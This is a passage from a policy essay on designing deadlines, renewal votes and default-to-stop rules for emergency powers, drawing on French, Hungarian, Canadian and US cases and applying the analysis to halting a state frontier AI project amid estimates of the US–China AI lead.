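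Even a strong court case takes time, and a war or a secret programme could be over before the final appeal. The executive can also stop the activity just before it loses, which achieves the deadline's purpose but avoids a ruling that would bind the executive next time.

### Taking the trigger away from the executive

These remedies all fail if the executive can decide that the deadline has not arrived. The clock in the War Powers Resolution runs only while hostilities are under way or imminent, and the President is the first to judge whether they are. In 2011 the Obama administration said that air strikes on Libya were not hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk. In November 2025 the Trump administration said the same about strikes on boats, though two months earlier it had reported similar strikes to Congress under the Resolution.

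A fixed calendar date, such as the one in section 702, is much harder to dispute. It suits a power that Congress grants in advance, but nobody can set a date for an emergency that has not begun. For such an emergency, the drafter needs to start the clock at an event that outsiders can see, such as the first missile fired or the first ship seized.

The deadline also needs a rule for truces. A House resolution on Iran by the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick would have excluded the ceasefire from the 60 days, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Analysing US Congressional oversight over the Iran war*. That would at least have settled whether a truce resets the clock, but it would also have written a pause in the count into law. A stricter clause would keep counting through any truce. That would be harsh on a President who had made a real peace and then faced a new attack, so the clause might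 allow a new count after, say, a year without any use of the power.

No list of events will cover everything. The members of Congress who wrote the 1973 law could not have had armed drones in mind. A drafter could let an independent official decide doubtful cases, but the President may be able to dismiss that official, and having the official answer to Congress instead would raise constitutional problems.

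For the power to requisition ships, a drafter could combine several of these devices:

- *The 90 days begin with the first requisition and continue through any pause. After day 90, no officer may spend money from any source to operate a requisitioned ship, except to return it, and its owner may sue to recover it.*

An owner whose ship the government has taken can enforce the deadline better than anyone who could sue over a war. He knows where his ship is and wants it back, and a court can order the government to return it.

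## Set the length of the clock and the vote for renewal

The ship clause gives the President 90 days, after which he needs an Act of Congress to continue. A drafter could instead set the limit at 12 days or a year, and could require the approval of 60% of each house rather than a bare majority. Other countries have used time limits and voting thresholds across that range, and some have renewed their emergencies often enough to show how each works over time.

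### The first period

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) argues that the executive should act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter. He would allow one week if the legislature is already in session and at most two weeks if it is not. The time limits in national laws vary far more. The first three rows below come from France's 1955 law on states of emergency, the UK's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 and Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988. Ackerman describes the other three.

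| Country | First period | Extensions | Vote for an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 days | Any length that Parliament chooses | Ordinary statute |
| UK | 30 days, or 7 days from reaching Parliament if the two houses do not approve | New regulations for another 30 days | Majority of each house |
| Canada (public order) | 30 days, but ministers must seek approval within 7 sitting days | 30 days | Majority of each house |
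| South Africa | 21 days | Up to 3 months | Majority of the Assembly once, then 60% |
| Poland | Up to 90 days | One only, of 60 days | Majority of the lower house |
| Israel | Up to a year | Up to a year, any number of times | Simple majority |

France declared an emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Police could then search homes without a judge's warrant and confine suspects to their home towns. The government needed a statute to extend the emergency beyond 12 days and got one within a week, by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly. In February 2016 the Assembly extended the emergency again, by 212 to 31. The third extension, in May, passed by 46 to 20 in a chamber of 577 deputies.

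A short clock can make renewal routine, because members stop attending votes whose result they already know. The deadline in France's emergency still had some effect, since President Hollande said on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and the Assembly then voted 489 to 26 for six more months. The emergency ended in November 2017 after six extensions, almost two years after it began. By then Parliament had put versions of several of the powers into ordinary law.

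The 12-day limit applied only to the first period. Later extensions grew from two or three months to six or more, so a drafter who caps the first period should also cap the extensions.

Hungary is usually cited as the example of an emergency power with no time limit, but its longest emergency was under rules that had deadlines. In March 2020 its Parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic and set no end date, then repealed that act in June, after less than three months. The longest emergency began in May 2022, when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán declared a new "state of danger", citing the war in Ukraine. According to DT Europe, Parliament extended it several times, most recently by 180 days, to 13 May 2026. Orbán's party had enough seats to pass every extension by itself, so the deadlines affected only when it voted.

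The end of that emergency shows how measures become entrenched over a long period. Péter Magyar, whose party defeated Orbán in April 2026, wanted to end rule by decree. But he asked the outgoing government to extend it to 31 May, because about 160 decrees still in force would otherwise have become invalid overnight. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the government refused, and that the new Parliament turned the decrees into law at its first sitting on 9 May.

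The measures it kept included a subsidised fuel price and a pause on loan payments for farmers hit by frost or drought. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) also lists simplified administrative procedures and rules on energy supply. Farmers and businesses had come to depend on these measures, whatever they thought of the emergency. Six months was therefore too long for a legislature that renewed without review. Given the government's majority, a shorter period might not have helped, but a rule that each decree expired separately would have spread out the work of review.

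Crisis legislation that Congress passes after an attack can reasonably run longer than an executive declaration, because Congress has already considered it. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests that such laws expire after four to five years. It proposes that declarations a President makes under existing laws expire 60 days into the next session of Congress.

That second rule would give Congress time to act, but the length would depend heavily on when the President declared the emergency. Sessions normally begin in early January, so a declaration on 4 January would give the President about 14 months, while one on 20 December would give about two and a half. Setting a fixed number of days would avoid this variation.

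The clause must also define a day. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can count calendar days or only days in session, can leave out weekends and holidays, and should settle whether the first day counts. The counting method can matter more than the number of days. England's first lockdown regulations, made under public health law on 26 March 2020, needed Parliament's approval within 28 days, but the count excluded the Easter recess. The House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May, 39 days after ministers made them. For an emergency power, it is safer to count calendar days and require the legislature to be recalled if it is away. The Civil Contingencies Act requires a recall within five days.

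British ministers could have used that stricter Act in the pandemic but did not. South Africa's government likewise used its Disaster Management Act, under which a minister can extend a state of disaster month by month without a vote. The pandemic state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. Both governments may have had other reasons, but a strict clock does little if a looser law gives similar powers. Ackerman (2004) makes this point in *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics. He argues that Congress should cut back the President's other powers until the new emergency law gives significantly more than they do, because otherwise the President would never ask for it.

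### The vote for renewal

Under South Africa's constitution, the first extension of an emergency needs 201 votes in the 400-member National Assembly, and each later one needs 240. Ackerman calls this increase a breakthrough, but he thinks the required vote stops rising too soon, because the African National Congress held 266 seats when he wrote and could have extended an emergency indefinitely on its own.

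He proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator". After the executive's first week or two, a simple majority can sustain the emergency for two or three months. Renewal then requires 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two months after that, and 80% every two months from then on.

The table applies those steps to Congress, assuming that both houses must approve, every seat is filled and everyone votes. A large enough group in either house can end the emergency.

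| Stage | Share needed | Representatives who can end it | Senators who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | No vote | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 175 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 131 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 88 | 21 |

If senators can filibuster the renewal, 41 of them can already block it at the majority stage, so the rule makes no difference in the Senate until the required vote reaches 70%. In the House, it makes a difference from the 60% stage, when ending the emergency takes 43 fewer members than at the majority stage.

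Ackerman gives several reasons for making renewal harder over time. Months of detention without normal evidence harm a person more than a week of it. The governing party can less easily campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency needs the opposition's votes to continue. A President who expects to need those votes later has a reason to use his powers with restraint. Members who dislike the emergency also get political cover, because they can vote yes twice, when doing so does them no harm, and then say the emergency has gone on long enough.

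We can roughly test Ackerman's thresholds by applying them in turn to the French extensions, counting only votes for or against. The first extension would have needed a simple majority and got 99%. The second would have needed 60% and got 87%. The third would have needed 70% and fallen one vote short, with 46 out of 66. The emergency would then have ended in May 2016, about seven weeks before the attack in Nice. But the government would certainly have brought in more of its own deputies if the result had been in doubt.

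The example also shows why the law should specify whether a threshold is a share of votes cast or of all members. Those 46 votes were about 70% of the votes cast but only 8% of the Assembly. South Africa counts all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This rule prevents a nearly empty chamber from renewing a power, and it is probably the better choice for any power that a legislature renews often.

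The threshold also has to exceed the number of seats that one party can expect to win. Orbán's alliance won 135 of Hungary's 199 seats in 2022, two more than a two-thirds rule would require. A human rights group's brief, summarised in eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), argued that even a formal requirement for parliamentary authorisation did not limit a government with a stable majority of that size. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when the government used an emergency decree to end pending court cases, including one brought by Budapest, over a payment it demanded from local authorities. Under Ackerman's rule, the government would have needed five votes from other parties at a 70% threshold and 25 at 80%.

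The African National Congress won only 159 seats in South Africa's 2024 election, so it would now need 81 votes from other parties to meet the 60% threshold for renewal, which Ackerman thought too weak.

### Ending the power or shrinking it

Ackerman wants a single yes-or-no vote on all the emergency powers. David Cole objected that different powers need different time limits, and Ackerman concedes that this may be right in the abstract. For example, a government might spend heavily on checkpoints around reservoirs and then have to abandon them after two months. Ackerman accepts that waste because separate votes would let legislators obscure who is responsible for what and let agencies lobby to keep the powers they like.

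To see the effect of this choice, suppose the first vote set executive authority at 5 on the 0-to-10 scale, a lapse would take it to 0, and the senators whose votes complete majorities of 60%, 70% and 80% want it at 3, 2 and 1, respectively.

1. At the 60% stage, the senator at 3 is 2 away from the existing power and 3 away from a lapse, so she renews it.
2. At 70%, the senator at 2 is 3 away from the existing power and only 2 away from a lapse. If she must vote on the whole package, the power ends.
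3. If members can amend the package, she will accept up to 4, and the power continues at that level. At 80% the senator at 1 will accept up to 2.

If each renewal needs a larger majority and members can amend the powers, the powers shrink step by step. Without amendments, the powers end all at once, perhaps while most members still want some of them. Amendments seem better for a danger that fades slowly, provided that they can only remove powers, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act. Ackerman's single vote is better when the powers make sense only together, or when the public needs to know exactly who voted to keep them.

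Poland's rule is stricter than either, since an emergency must end after 90 days and one 60-day extension, even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks this invites governments to break the law when the danger is real. A rule requiring an 80% vote for renewal lets the emergency continue if legislators overwhelmingly support it.

His proposal also covers an executive who lets an emergency lapse and declares it again the next day. The majority needed for a new declaration would start at the level the old emergency had reached, then fall on the same timetable. If an emergency ended at the 80% stage, a new declaration would need 80% for the first two months, 70% for the next two, then 60%, then a simple majority. The risk is an unrelated attack in the first week, when 21 senators could block a new declaration. They would be under great public pressure not to, and a drafter could also exempt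 emergencies that arise from a new event.

### What the critics say

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that undecided members would drift away from the larger camp with each vote, as Ackerman expects. These members could instead be drawn into it. Tribe and Gudridge rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, which describes people suppressing their own views when most others disagree, and like-minded groups becoming more extreme in what they already thought. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may make both effects worse.

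According to Tribe and Gudridge, Ackerman replied that they were borrowing methods better suited to studying juries. They concede that nobody can know the answer in advance. The French record fits neither side well. The share voting for renewal fell over the first six months, much as Ackerman predicts, but jumped to 95% after Nice. Events seem to have mattered more than the number of earlier votes.

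Tribe and Gudridge also object that the emergencies would last too long. "Hundreds of days is not a short time," they write, and they argue that if attacks came every five years, six-month emergencies would fill a very large share of the years between. The share would be a tenth, which is a lot for people detained without charge but much less than under a rule like Israel's, where the emergency has lasted since the state's creation. They have a better point when they say that the most effective protection against terrorism is often dull, permanent work, such as translating and sharing information. A legislature should authorize that work in an ordinary statute, because no time limit on emergency powers will suit it.

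They also question whether a statute can set supermajority rules for Congress. Ackerman answered that his critics had not seriously contested his legal case. Even if he is right, a statutory rule would be weak in the United States. Once renewal needed 70 senators, the President's allies could instead extend the power by ordinary law, which needs 60 senators, 218 representatives and his signature. The 70% and 80% steps would then matter only if members were embarrassed to go around them. South Africa's threshold is in its constitution, which the same majority cannot amend so easily.

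Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object to the assumptions behind such schemes. Their *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), published a few months before Ackerman's article, defended the courts' practice of deferring to the executive in a crisis. Their later article, *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, argues that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than in normal times. They were writing about courts, but the argument extends to voting rules. If a simple majority can be trusted with criminal law and taxes, it is hard to see why it needs a special restraint when it votes on emergency powers.

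A possible reply is that an emergency gives the executive unusual control over information and, as Ackerman fears, an advantage at elections. The worry about elections looks weaker than it did in 2004. France voted during a state of emergency in 2017, as did Hungary in 2026, and the governing party lost heavily both times. Control over information remains a problem, and requiring a larger majority for each renewal may make it worse, because an executive that needs opposition votes has more reason to hide its mistakes.

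Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, raises a different objection, that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Vermeule was criticizing Ackerman's later book, but the objection can also be made to the escalator. If frightened legislators give the executive whatever it asks for, they will presumably also pass a law suspending the 80% rule. Ackerman had already advised Congress to write the framework in a calm period, and to postpone the subject if another attack came first. That advice addresses how to enact the rule but not how to keep it in force, which only a constitution does much to ensure.

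A high threshold has another drawback. At the 80% stage, 21 senators can block renewal to demand something unrelated to the emergency. In the fight over section 702, lawmakers made demands about a digital currency and voter identification, even though renewal needed far fewer votes than that. The smaller the group that can end a power, the more likely it is that some group of that size wants something else badly enough to threaten to block renewal. So a fixed 60% of all members seems a better general choice than a rising scale in countries where no party regularly wins that many seats. A rising scale is justified mainly for powers such as detention, where the harm to each person grows with time and the legislature would rather risk ending the power too early.

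### What the executive may do before the vote

Canada's Emergencies Act lets a declaration take full effect at once. The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, after truck drivers and other protesters had blocked central Ottawa for weeks. Banks froze more than 200 accounts, and police cleared the streets between 18 and 20 February. The House of Commons approved the declaration on 21 February, by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating.

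So the law worked as written, and the emergency lasted only nine days, but the first vote came after the main operation was over. When the executive can finish the job before the vote, the clock limits only what the executive does next. Canada's Act partly makes up for this by requiring an inquiry afterwards. A Federal Court judge also ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable, but only in January 2024, almost two years after the emergency ended.

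A drafter can instead allow only those steps that the executive could later undo. For the ships, the clause might read:

- *Until Congress has approved the first requisition, the President may take and use a ship but may not sell, scrap or permanently alter it.*

This works for property but badly for a police operation or an air strike, where nobody can undo the useful part. In those cases, the drafter has to choose between a very short first period and approval in advance.

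If the executive must wait before acting, the length of the wait raises legal questions. The Congressional Research Service describes a statute with a 30-day wait that lengthens if Congress passes a resolution of disapproval. The extension gives the President time to decide whether to veto the resolution and, after a veto, gives Congress time to attempt an override. This keeps the executive from acting before that process is over. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may prolong a wait by its own vote.

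Lower courts have been more willing to uphold delays that Congress does not control case by case. Under a 1984 law on government contracts, a firm that loses a bid can protest to the Comptroller General, an official who answers to Congress. Work on the contract generally stops while he considers the protest, originally for up to 90 working days. Two appeals courts upheld the pause, partly because it was limited and the executive could go ahead in compelling circumstances. Another court struck down a delay that a board tied to Congress could impose on Washington's airport authority at its own discretion, and that the authority could not override. A fixed wait that starts with the executive's own report and has an exception for urgent cases is therefore the easiest to defend in court. The statute can also let Congress end the wait early by voting to approve.

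The same question arises at each renewal. If the old period runs out during a debate, a clause that extends the power "until Congress has voted" in practice makes continuation the default, since the President's allies can keep the power by never finishing the debate. Any such extension should be allowed only once and have its own time limit, perhaps a week.

### Guaranteeing a vote

Whether an emergency power lapses or continues without a vote, leaders who like that default can keep a measure off the schedule. A guaranteed vote therefore helps the power's supporters if it would otherwise lapse and its opponents if it would otherwise continue.

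Canada's Act is fairly strict. After declaring an emergency, ministers must put a confirmation motion to both houses within seven sitting days. Each house must begin debating it on the next sitting day and continue without interruption until it is ready to vote. If either house votes no, the declaration ends. Later, 20 members of the Commons or 10 senators can force a debate on revoking the emergency, which must start within three sitting days and last no more than ten hours. A small group can therefore demand a vote but needs a majority of its house to win it. This gives dissenters a regular hearing but little leverage to extract concessions, which makes it a good alternative to a very high voting threshold.

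In Congress, a fast-track procedure can guarantee a vote on renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can also require someone to introduce the measure, and can include an automatic "hookup" that links one house's resolution to the matching one in the other, so that the two do not pass separate versions. A hookup would have helped in 2020, when both houses voted to renew section 215 but never agreed on a text.

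A guarantee also has to work during the emergency. If an attack prevents the German parliament from meeting, a joint committee of its two houses can act in its place. The ARTICLE ONE Act would instead wait for the full legislature. A committee is quicker, but it lets a few dozen people approve powers over everyone else. Its approval should probably expire as soon as the full legislature can meet.

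Germany requires its two-thirds vote at the wrong stage of an emergency. Parliament must approve the highest level of emergency, the "state of defence", by that margin. Ackerman notes that it then continues until both houses vote to end it. Members have to reach the higher threshold at the start, when they know least and are most afraid, and they don't have to vote again.

Ackerman would give the opposition a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that later votes are better informed. The opposition would also supply the chairs, although the legislative majority would choose each one from three nominees. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the other members before each renewal vote, in secret if necessary. No established democracy had gone this far when he wrote. A more modest version would bar a renewal vote until the executive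 had handed over specified documents. Under a default-to-stop rule, an executive that withheld them would lose the power.

### Signs that a setting is failing

| Setting | What it favours | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| First period of one to three weeks | Early control by the legislature | The executive uses a looser law, or renewals pass in a nearly empty chamber |
| First period of several months | Planning and continuity | Even opponents ask for more time because too much depends on the power |
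| Simple majority | The governing party | Every renewal passes on party lines |
| Fixed 60% of all members | The main opposition party | One party wins 60% of the seats |
| Majorities that rise to 80% | Small minorities and an early end | Holdouts demand unrelated concessions, or an ordinary law bypasses the rule |
| Full authority before the vote | Speed | The operation is over before members vote |
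| Only reversible steps before the vote | The legislature's freedom to refuse | Officials describe permanent steps as temporary |
| No guaranteed vote | Leaders who control the schedule | The default takes effect although most members wanted the opposite |
| Guaranteed vote | The side that the default works against | Members vote on time but without the documents they need |

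## Weigh the cost of stopping while rivals continue

If Congress lets the power to requisition ships lapse by mistake, it can renew the power a week later, and the President can take the ships again. A state AI project (a frontier AI effort that a government runs or directs) is harder to restart without loss. While the project is stopped, foreign developers can reduce its lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival), and a later vote does not restore that time. A default-to-stop rule may still be better for such a project. To decide, a drafter has to compare the harm each default does when it produces the wrong result.

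### Compare the two kinds of error

Suppose Congress must choose the default now, without knowing whether the project will deserve to continue when the deadline arrives. Let S be the cost of stopping it when it should have continued, and C the cost of continuing it when it should have stopped. This example uses invented probabilities:

- There is a 70% chance that continuing will be right.
- Under a default-to-stop rule, Congress fails to renew a justified power 15% of the time and renews an unjustified one 50% of the time.
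- Under a default-to-continue rule, a justified power always survives, and an unjustified one survives 90% of the time.

The expected losses follow from multiplying these out.

1. A default-to-stop rule wrongly ends the project with probability 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and wrongly continues it with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It loses 0.105S + 0.15C.
2. A default-to-continue rule wrongly continues the project with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. It loses 0.27C.
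3. The default-to-stop rule is better when 0.105S + 0.15C is less than 0.27C, which means when S is below about 1.14C.

Over 1,000 such projects, the default-to-stop rule would wrongly end 105 and prevent 120 wrongful continuations. The rule is therefore worth having unless a wrongful stop does at least 14% more harm than a wrongful continuation.

The table changes the inputs, one at a time.

| Change to the example | Default-to-stop is better if S is below |
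|---|---|
| None | 1.14C |
| Continuing is right 50% of the time | 2.67C |
| Continuing is right 90% of the time | 0.30C |
| Congress fails to renew a justified power 5% of the time | 3.43C |
| Congress fails to renew a justified power 30% of the time | 0.57C |
| Congress renews an unjustified power 20% of the time | 2.00C |
| Congress renews an unjustified power 80% of the time | 0.29C |
| An unjustified power always survives if it never lapses | 1.43C |

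The limit on S varies more than tenfold across the table, too much for 1.14 to count as a finding. The method is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two legislators who both fear foreign rivals may still differ because one expects Congress to examine the project properly at each renewal and the other expects it to approve whatever the executive sends.

Past emergencies provide evidence for a few of these inputs. A national emergency that the President wants to keep has almost always survived, so 90% may be too low. In Hungary, where one party could pass every extension alone, the chance of renewing an unjustified power was close to 100%, so a deadline would prevent almost nothing. The 15% can't be estimated from past emergencies because people still disagree about whether the powers that lapsed were justified.

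*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can move. A slow Congress is more likely both to let a justified power lapse and to leave an unjustified one in force, so slowness alone doesn't favour either default. If Congress fails to renew a justified power 30% of the time and never ends an unjustified one, the limit is 0.71C. Slowness favours continuing in this example only because the example doubles the rate of failed renewals but raises the rate of failure to end unjustified powers by a ninth.

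The inputs also affect one another. If members know that a lapse would be very harmful, more of them will vote to renew, which lowers the 15%, but holdouts will also have more to bargain with. Congress can also repair a mistaken lapse. The surveillance lapse of 2015 lasted one day, while the one in 2026 went on for months, so S should be an average over short and long stops.

### What a rival adds to the cost of a stop

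When a power over ships lapses wrongly, the cost is mostly disruption. An AI project also loses some of its lead:

1. The project is four months ahead, or about 120 days.
2. It halts for 60 days, while its rival keeps its usual pace and copies nothing.
3. The lead falls to 60 days, so the halt has used half of it.

The rival may not keep its usual pace. If it worked at one and a half times that pace, perhaps because it hired people who left the halted project, it would gain 90 days and cut the project's lead to 30. At half pace it would gain only 30 days. Restarting the project also takes time. If that took 20 days and the rival kept its usual pace, the remaining lead would fall from 60 days to 40.

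Copying can change the result in either direction. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judges that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is "somewhat distilled". A long halt would leave such a rival with nothing new to copy. During a 60-day halt, though, it could keep training on the answers of models already on sale, so it probably wouldn't slow down much. If the rival steals the project's trained model, most of the lead disappears with or without a halt, so that loss does not belong in S.

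Losing 60 days of lead matters much more when it lets the rival get ahead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wrongly continuing causes a loss of 10 units, so the default-to-stop rule is better when S is below about 11.4. A 60-day halt causes a loss of 4 units from idle staff and computers, plus 0.1 for each day of lost lead, for a total of 10. Being overtaken adds another 5, which brings the total to 15.

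- With a four-month lead, S is 4 + 6 = 10, and default-to-stop is slightly better.
- With a one-month lead, the rival ends up a month ahead. S is 15, and default-to-continue is better.
- If Congress doesn't know the lead, default-to-stop is better as long as the chance that it is under 60 days is less than about 29%.

### How far ahead the United States is

The best-known estimates from 2026 measure the gap between countries only indirectly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep under their control. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was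 catching up with.

The open models also trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI separately calculated that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. A 60-day halt uses half of a four-month lead but only 29% of a seven-month one, so the method used to estimate the lead matters almost as much as the data.

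*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months, using a newer Chinese model.

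These studies give some indication of how the two countries compare, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. But they would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as similar overall to an American one released the previous December.

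After Kimi K3 came out, estimates of how far China trailed the U.S. in AI diverged. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest American models in tests of front-end coding. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, though he added that "the months are denser now" because AI was advancing faster.

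| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Share of the lead that a 60-day halt uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months | 50% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months | 29–50% |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average | 29% |
| Digital Watch, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months | 25% |
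| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months | 33% |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | 6 months | 33% |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3 and American models | 2 weeks | All of it, and the rival ends up 46 days ahead |

The claim that the lead had vanished looks too strong. American and British government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that it had based its estimate of the model's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

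Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that developers release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leader exactly. An analyst can count the lag from the next model above it or the next model below, and the two methods give different answers. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's results and compare the lines.

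These figures mostly compare released models, and none describes a state AI project. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, and governments would probably hold back more. A legislature should therefore expect an estimate of the lead to be wrong by several months, which may be as long as the lead itself. It could work through the decision for leads of two weeks, four months and eight months. If the best default is the same for all three, the uncertainty matters much less.

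### Harm that nobody can undo

A lost lead raises S, but wrongly continuing a programme can also have permanent effects. Congress can end wasteful spending at its next vote, but it cannot recall a published model. AISI notes that once an open-weight model is released, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its users, cut them off or withdraw it. The same would be true if a thief copied a model from a state AI project.

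Adding a 2% chance of a permanent harm worth 1,000 units to the earlier example raises C from 10 to 30 and the limit on S from about 11.4 to about 34. The default-to-stop rule is then better even with a one-month lead, where S is 15. But if the chance is only 0.1%, C is 11, the limit is about 12.6, and default-to-continue is better with that lead. When the possible harm is this large, the result depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

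Stopping one of two rival projects reduces the risk of an accident even if the other continues. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 3.96%, and stopping one cuts it by about half, to 2%. Supporters of continuing will reply that a rival will take the same risk anyway. That objection is stronger when the danger comes from what a capability lets people do, because then a halt may only change who has it first.

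Stopping can also cause permanent harm. In January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). If a lead in AI would let China's government entrench itself or dominate others, the harm from wrongly stopping could last as long as the harm from wrongly continuing. He also listed AI companies as a risk, since they control the data centres and have the most expertise. A state AI project that works through contractors would depend on those companies, so he gives reasons for raising both C and S.

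Rivals' safety practices also matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack on flawed software. A halt does more harm if it lets a less careful developer reach a dangerous capability first than if it only narrows the lead. C should count only the permanent harm that a halt would prevent, and S should include any permanent harm that the halt makes more likely.

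### What a deadline tells a rival

The calculations so far treat the rival's pace as given, but the default may affect what the rival does. An expiry date is public, so a foreign government knows when the project would lose its authority. If it expects the United States to halt anyway, it has less reason to offer a halt of its own.

How much a rival gains by waiting for a lapse depends on how likely the lapse is. If there is a 15% chance of a lapse that would stop the project for 60 days, a rival that waits can expect to gain nine days of lead on average. If the chance is 50%, it can expect to gain 30. A rival gains little by waiting if Congress reliably renews justified powers. The expiration date also matters less to a rival that intends to develop AI as fast as it can whatever the United States does.

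On the other hand, an automatic lapse can make a promise to stop more believable. A President might tell a foreign government, "We will stop on 1 June if you do." Under a default-to-continue rule, he has to order the halt, perhaps just as the project is about to produce something valuable, and the other government knows he will be tempted to break his word. Under a default-to-stop rule, his authority ends unless majorities in both houses vote to renew it, and the other government can see that vote much more easily than a decision inside the executive branch.

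This advantage depends on the project really stopping. A foreign government that followed American politics in 2026 saw collection under section 702 continue after the power lapsed, and a war continue past its 60-day deadline. That government would have good reason to ask who controls the money and the computers after 1 June. If the power lapsed but a savings clause kept the project running, the next promise would probably be less credible than if there had been no deadline.

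The negotiator also needs a believable threat to continue if the other side breaks the deal. A default-to-stop rule weakens that threat because the President cannot guarantee that Congress will renew. A dated lapse helps if the rival suspects that the United States will never stop, but it removes the rival's reason to make concessions if the rival suspects that Congress will stop the project anyway.

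### Make the stop depend on the rival

A legislature could try to avoid this problem by making the stop depend on what the rival does. The project might halt only while its lead is long enough, or only while the rival halts too.

Anthropic adopted a condition of the first kind in February 2026. Its earlier safety policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable for a company that cannot make its competitors stop, but a model does not become less dangerous because another developer has one nearly as good. If every developer followed the same rule, only the leader would ever pause, and in a close race nobody would.

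Suppose a law lets a halt continue only while the project is at least 90 days ahead of its rival. If the rival keeps its usual pace, the project could stop for 30 days with a four-month lead, for 90 days with a six-month lead, and not at all with a two-week lead. All three leads fall within the range of estimates published after Kimi K3 appeared, so whoever chooses the estimate decides whether the project stops.

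If the executive makes the choice, the rule has the same weakness as the War Powers Resolution, under which the President judged first whether hostilities had ended. Intelligence about foreign AI is mostly secret, and an agency that wants to continue could stress the alarming parts. The estimate can also change abruptly. Axios reported that American officials were reassuring themselves in the spring that China was six to 12 months behind, and that the release of one model in July undermined that view overnight. A project governed by a lead condition might have had to restart because of a coding benchmark, then halt again when the cyber results came in.

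If a halt is conditional on both sides stopping, there is no need to measure the lead, because it should stay roughly the same if both really stop. But each government would need some way to tell whether the other's computers were still training a frontier model, and each would worry about laboratories it did not know existed. If the United States stopped for 60 days and a rival four months behind cheated throughout, the United States would lose half its lead, just as it would if it had agreed to stop alone. A shorter halt limits that loss. Checking every two weeks would reduce it to about 14 days, or 12% of the lead, provided that the check could detect cheating.

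### The company pauses of 2026

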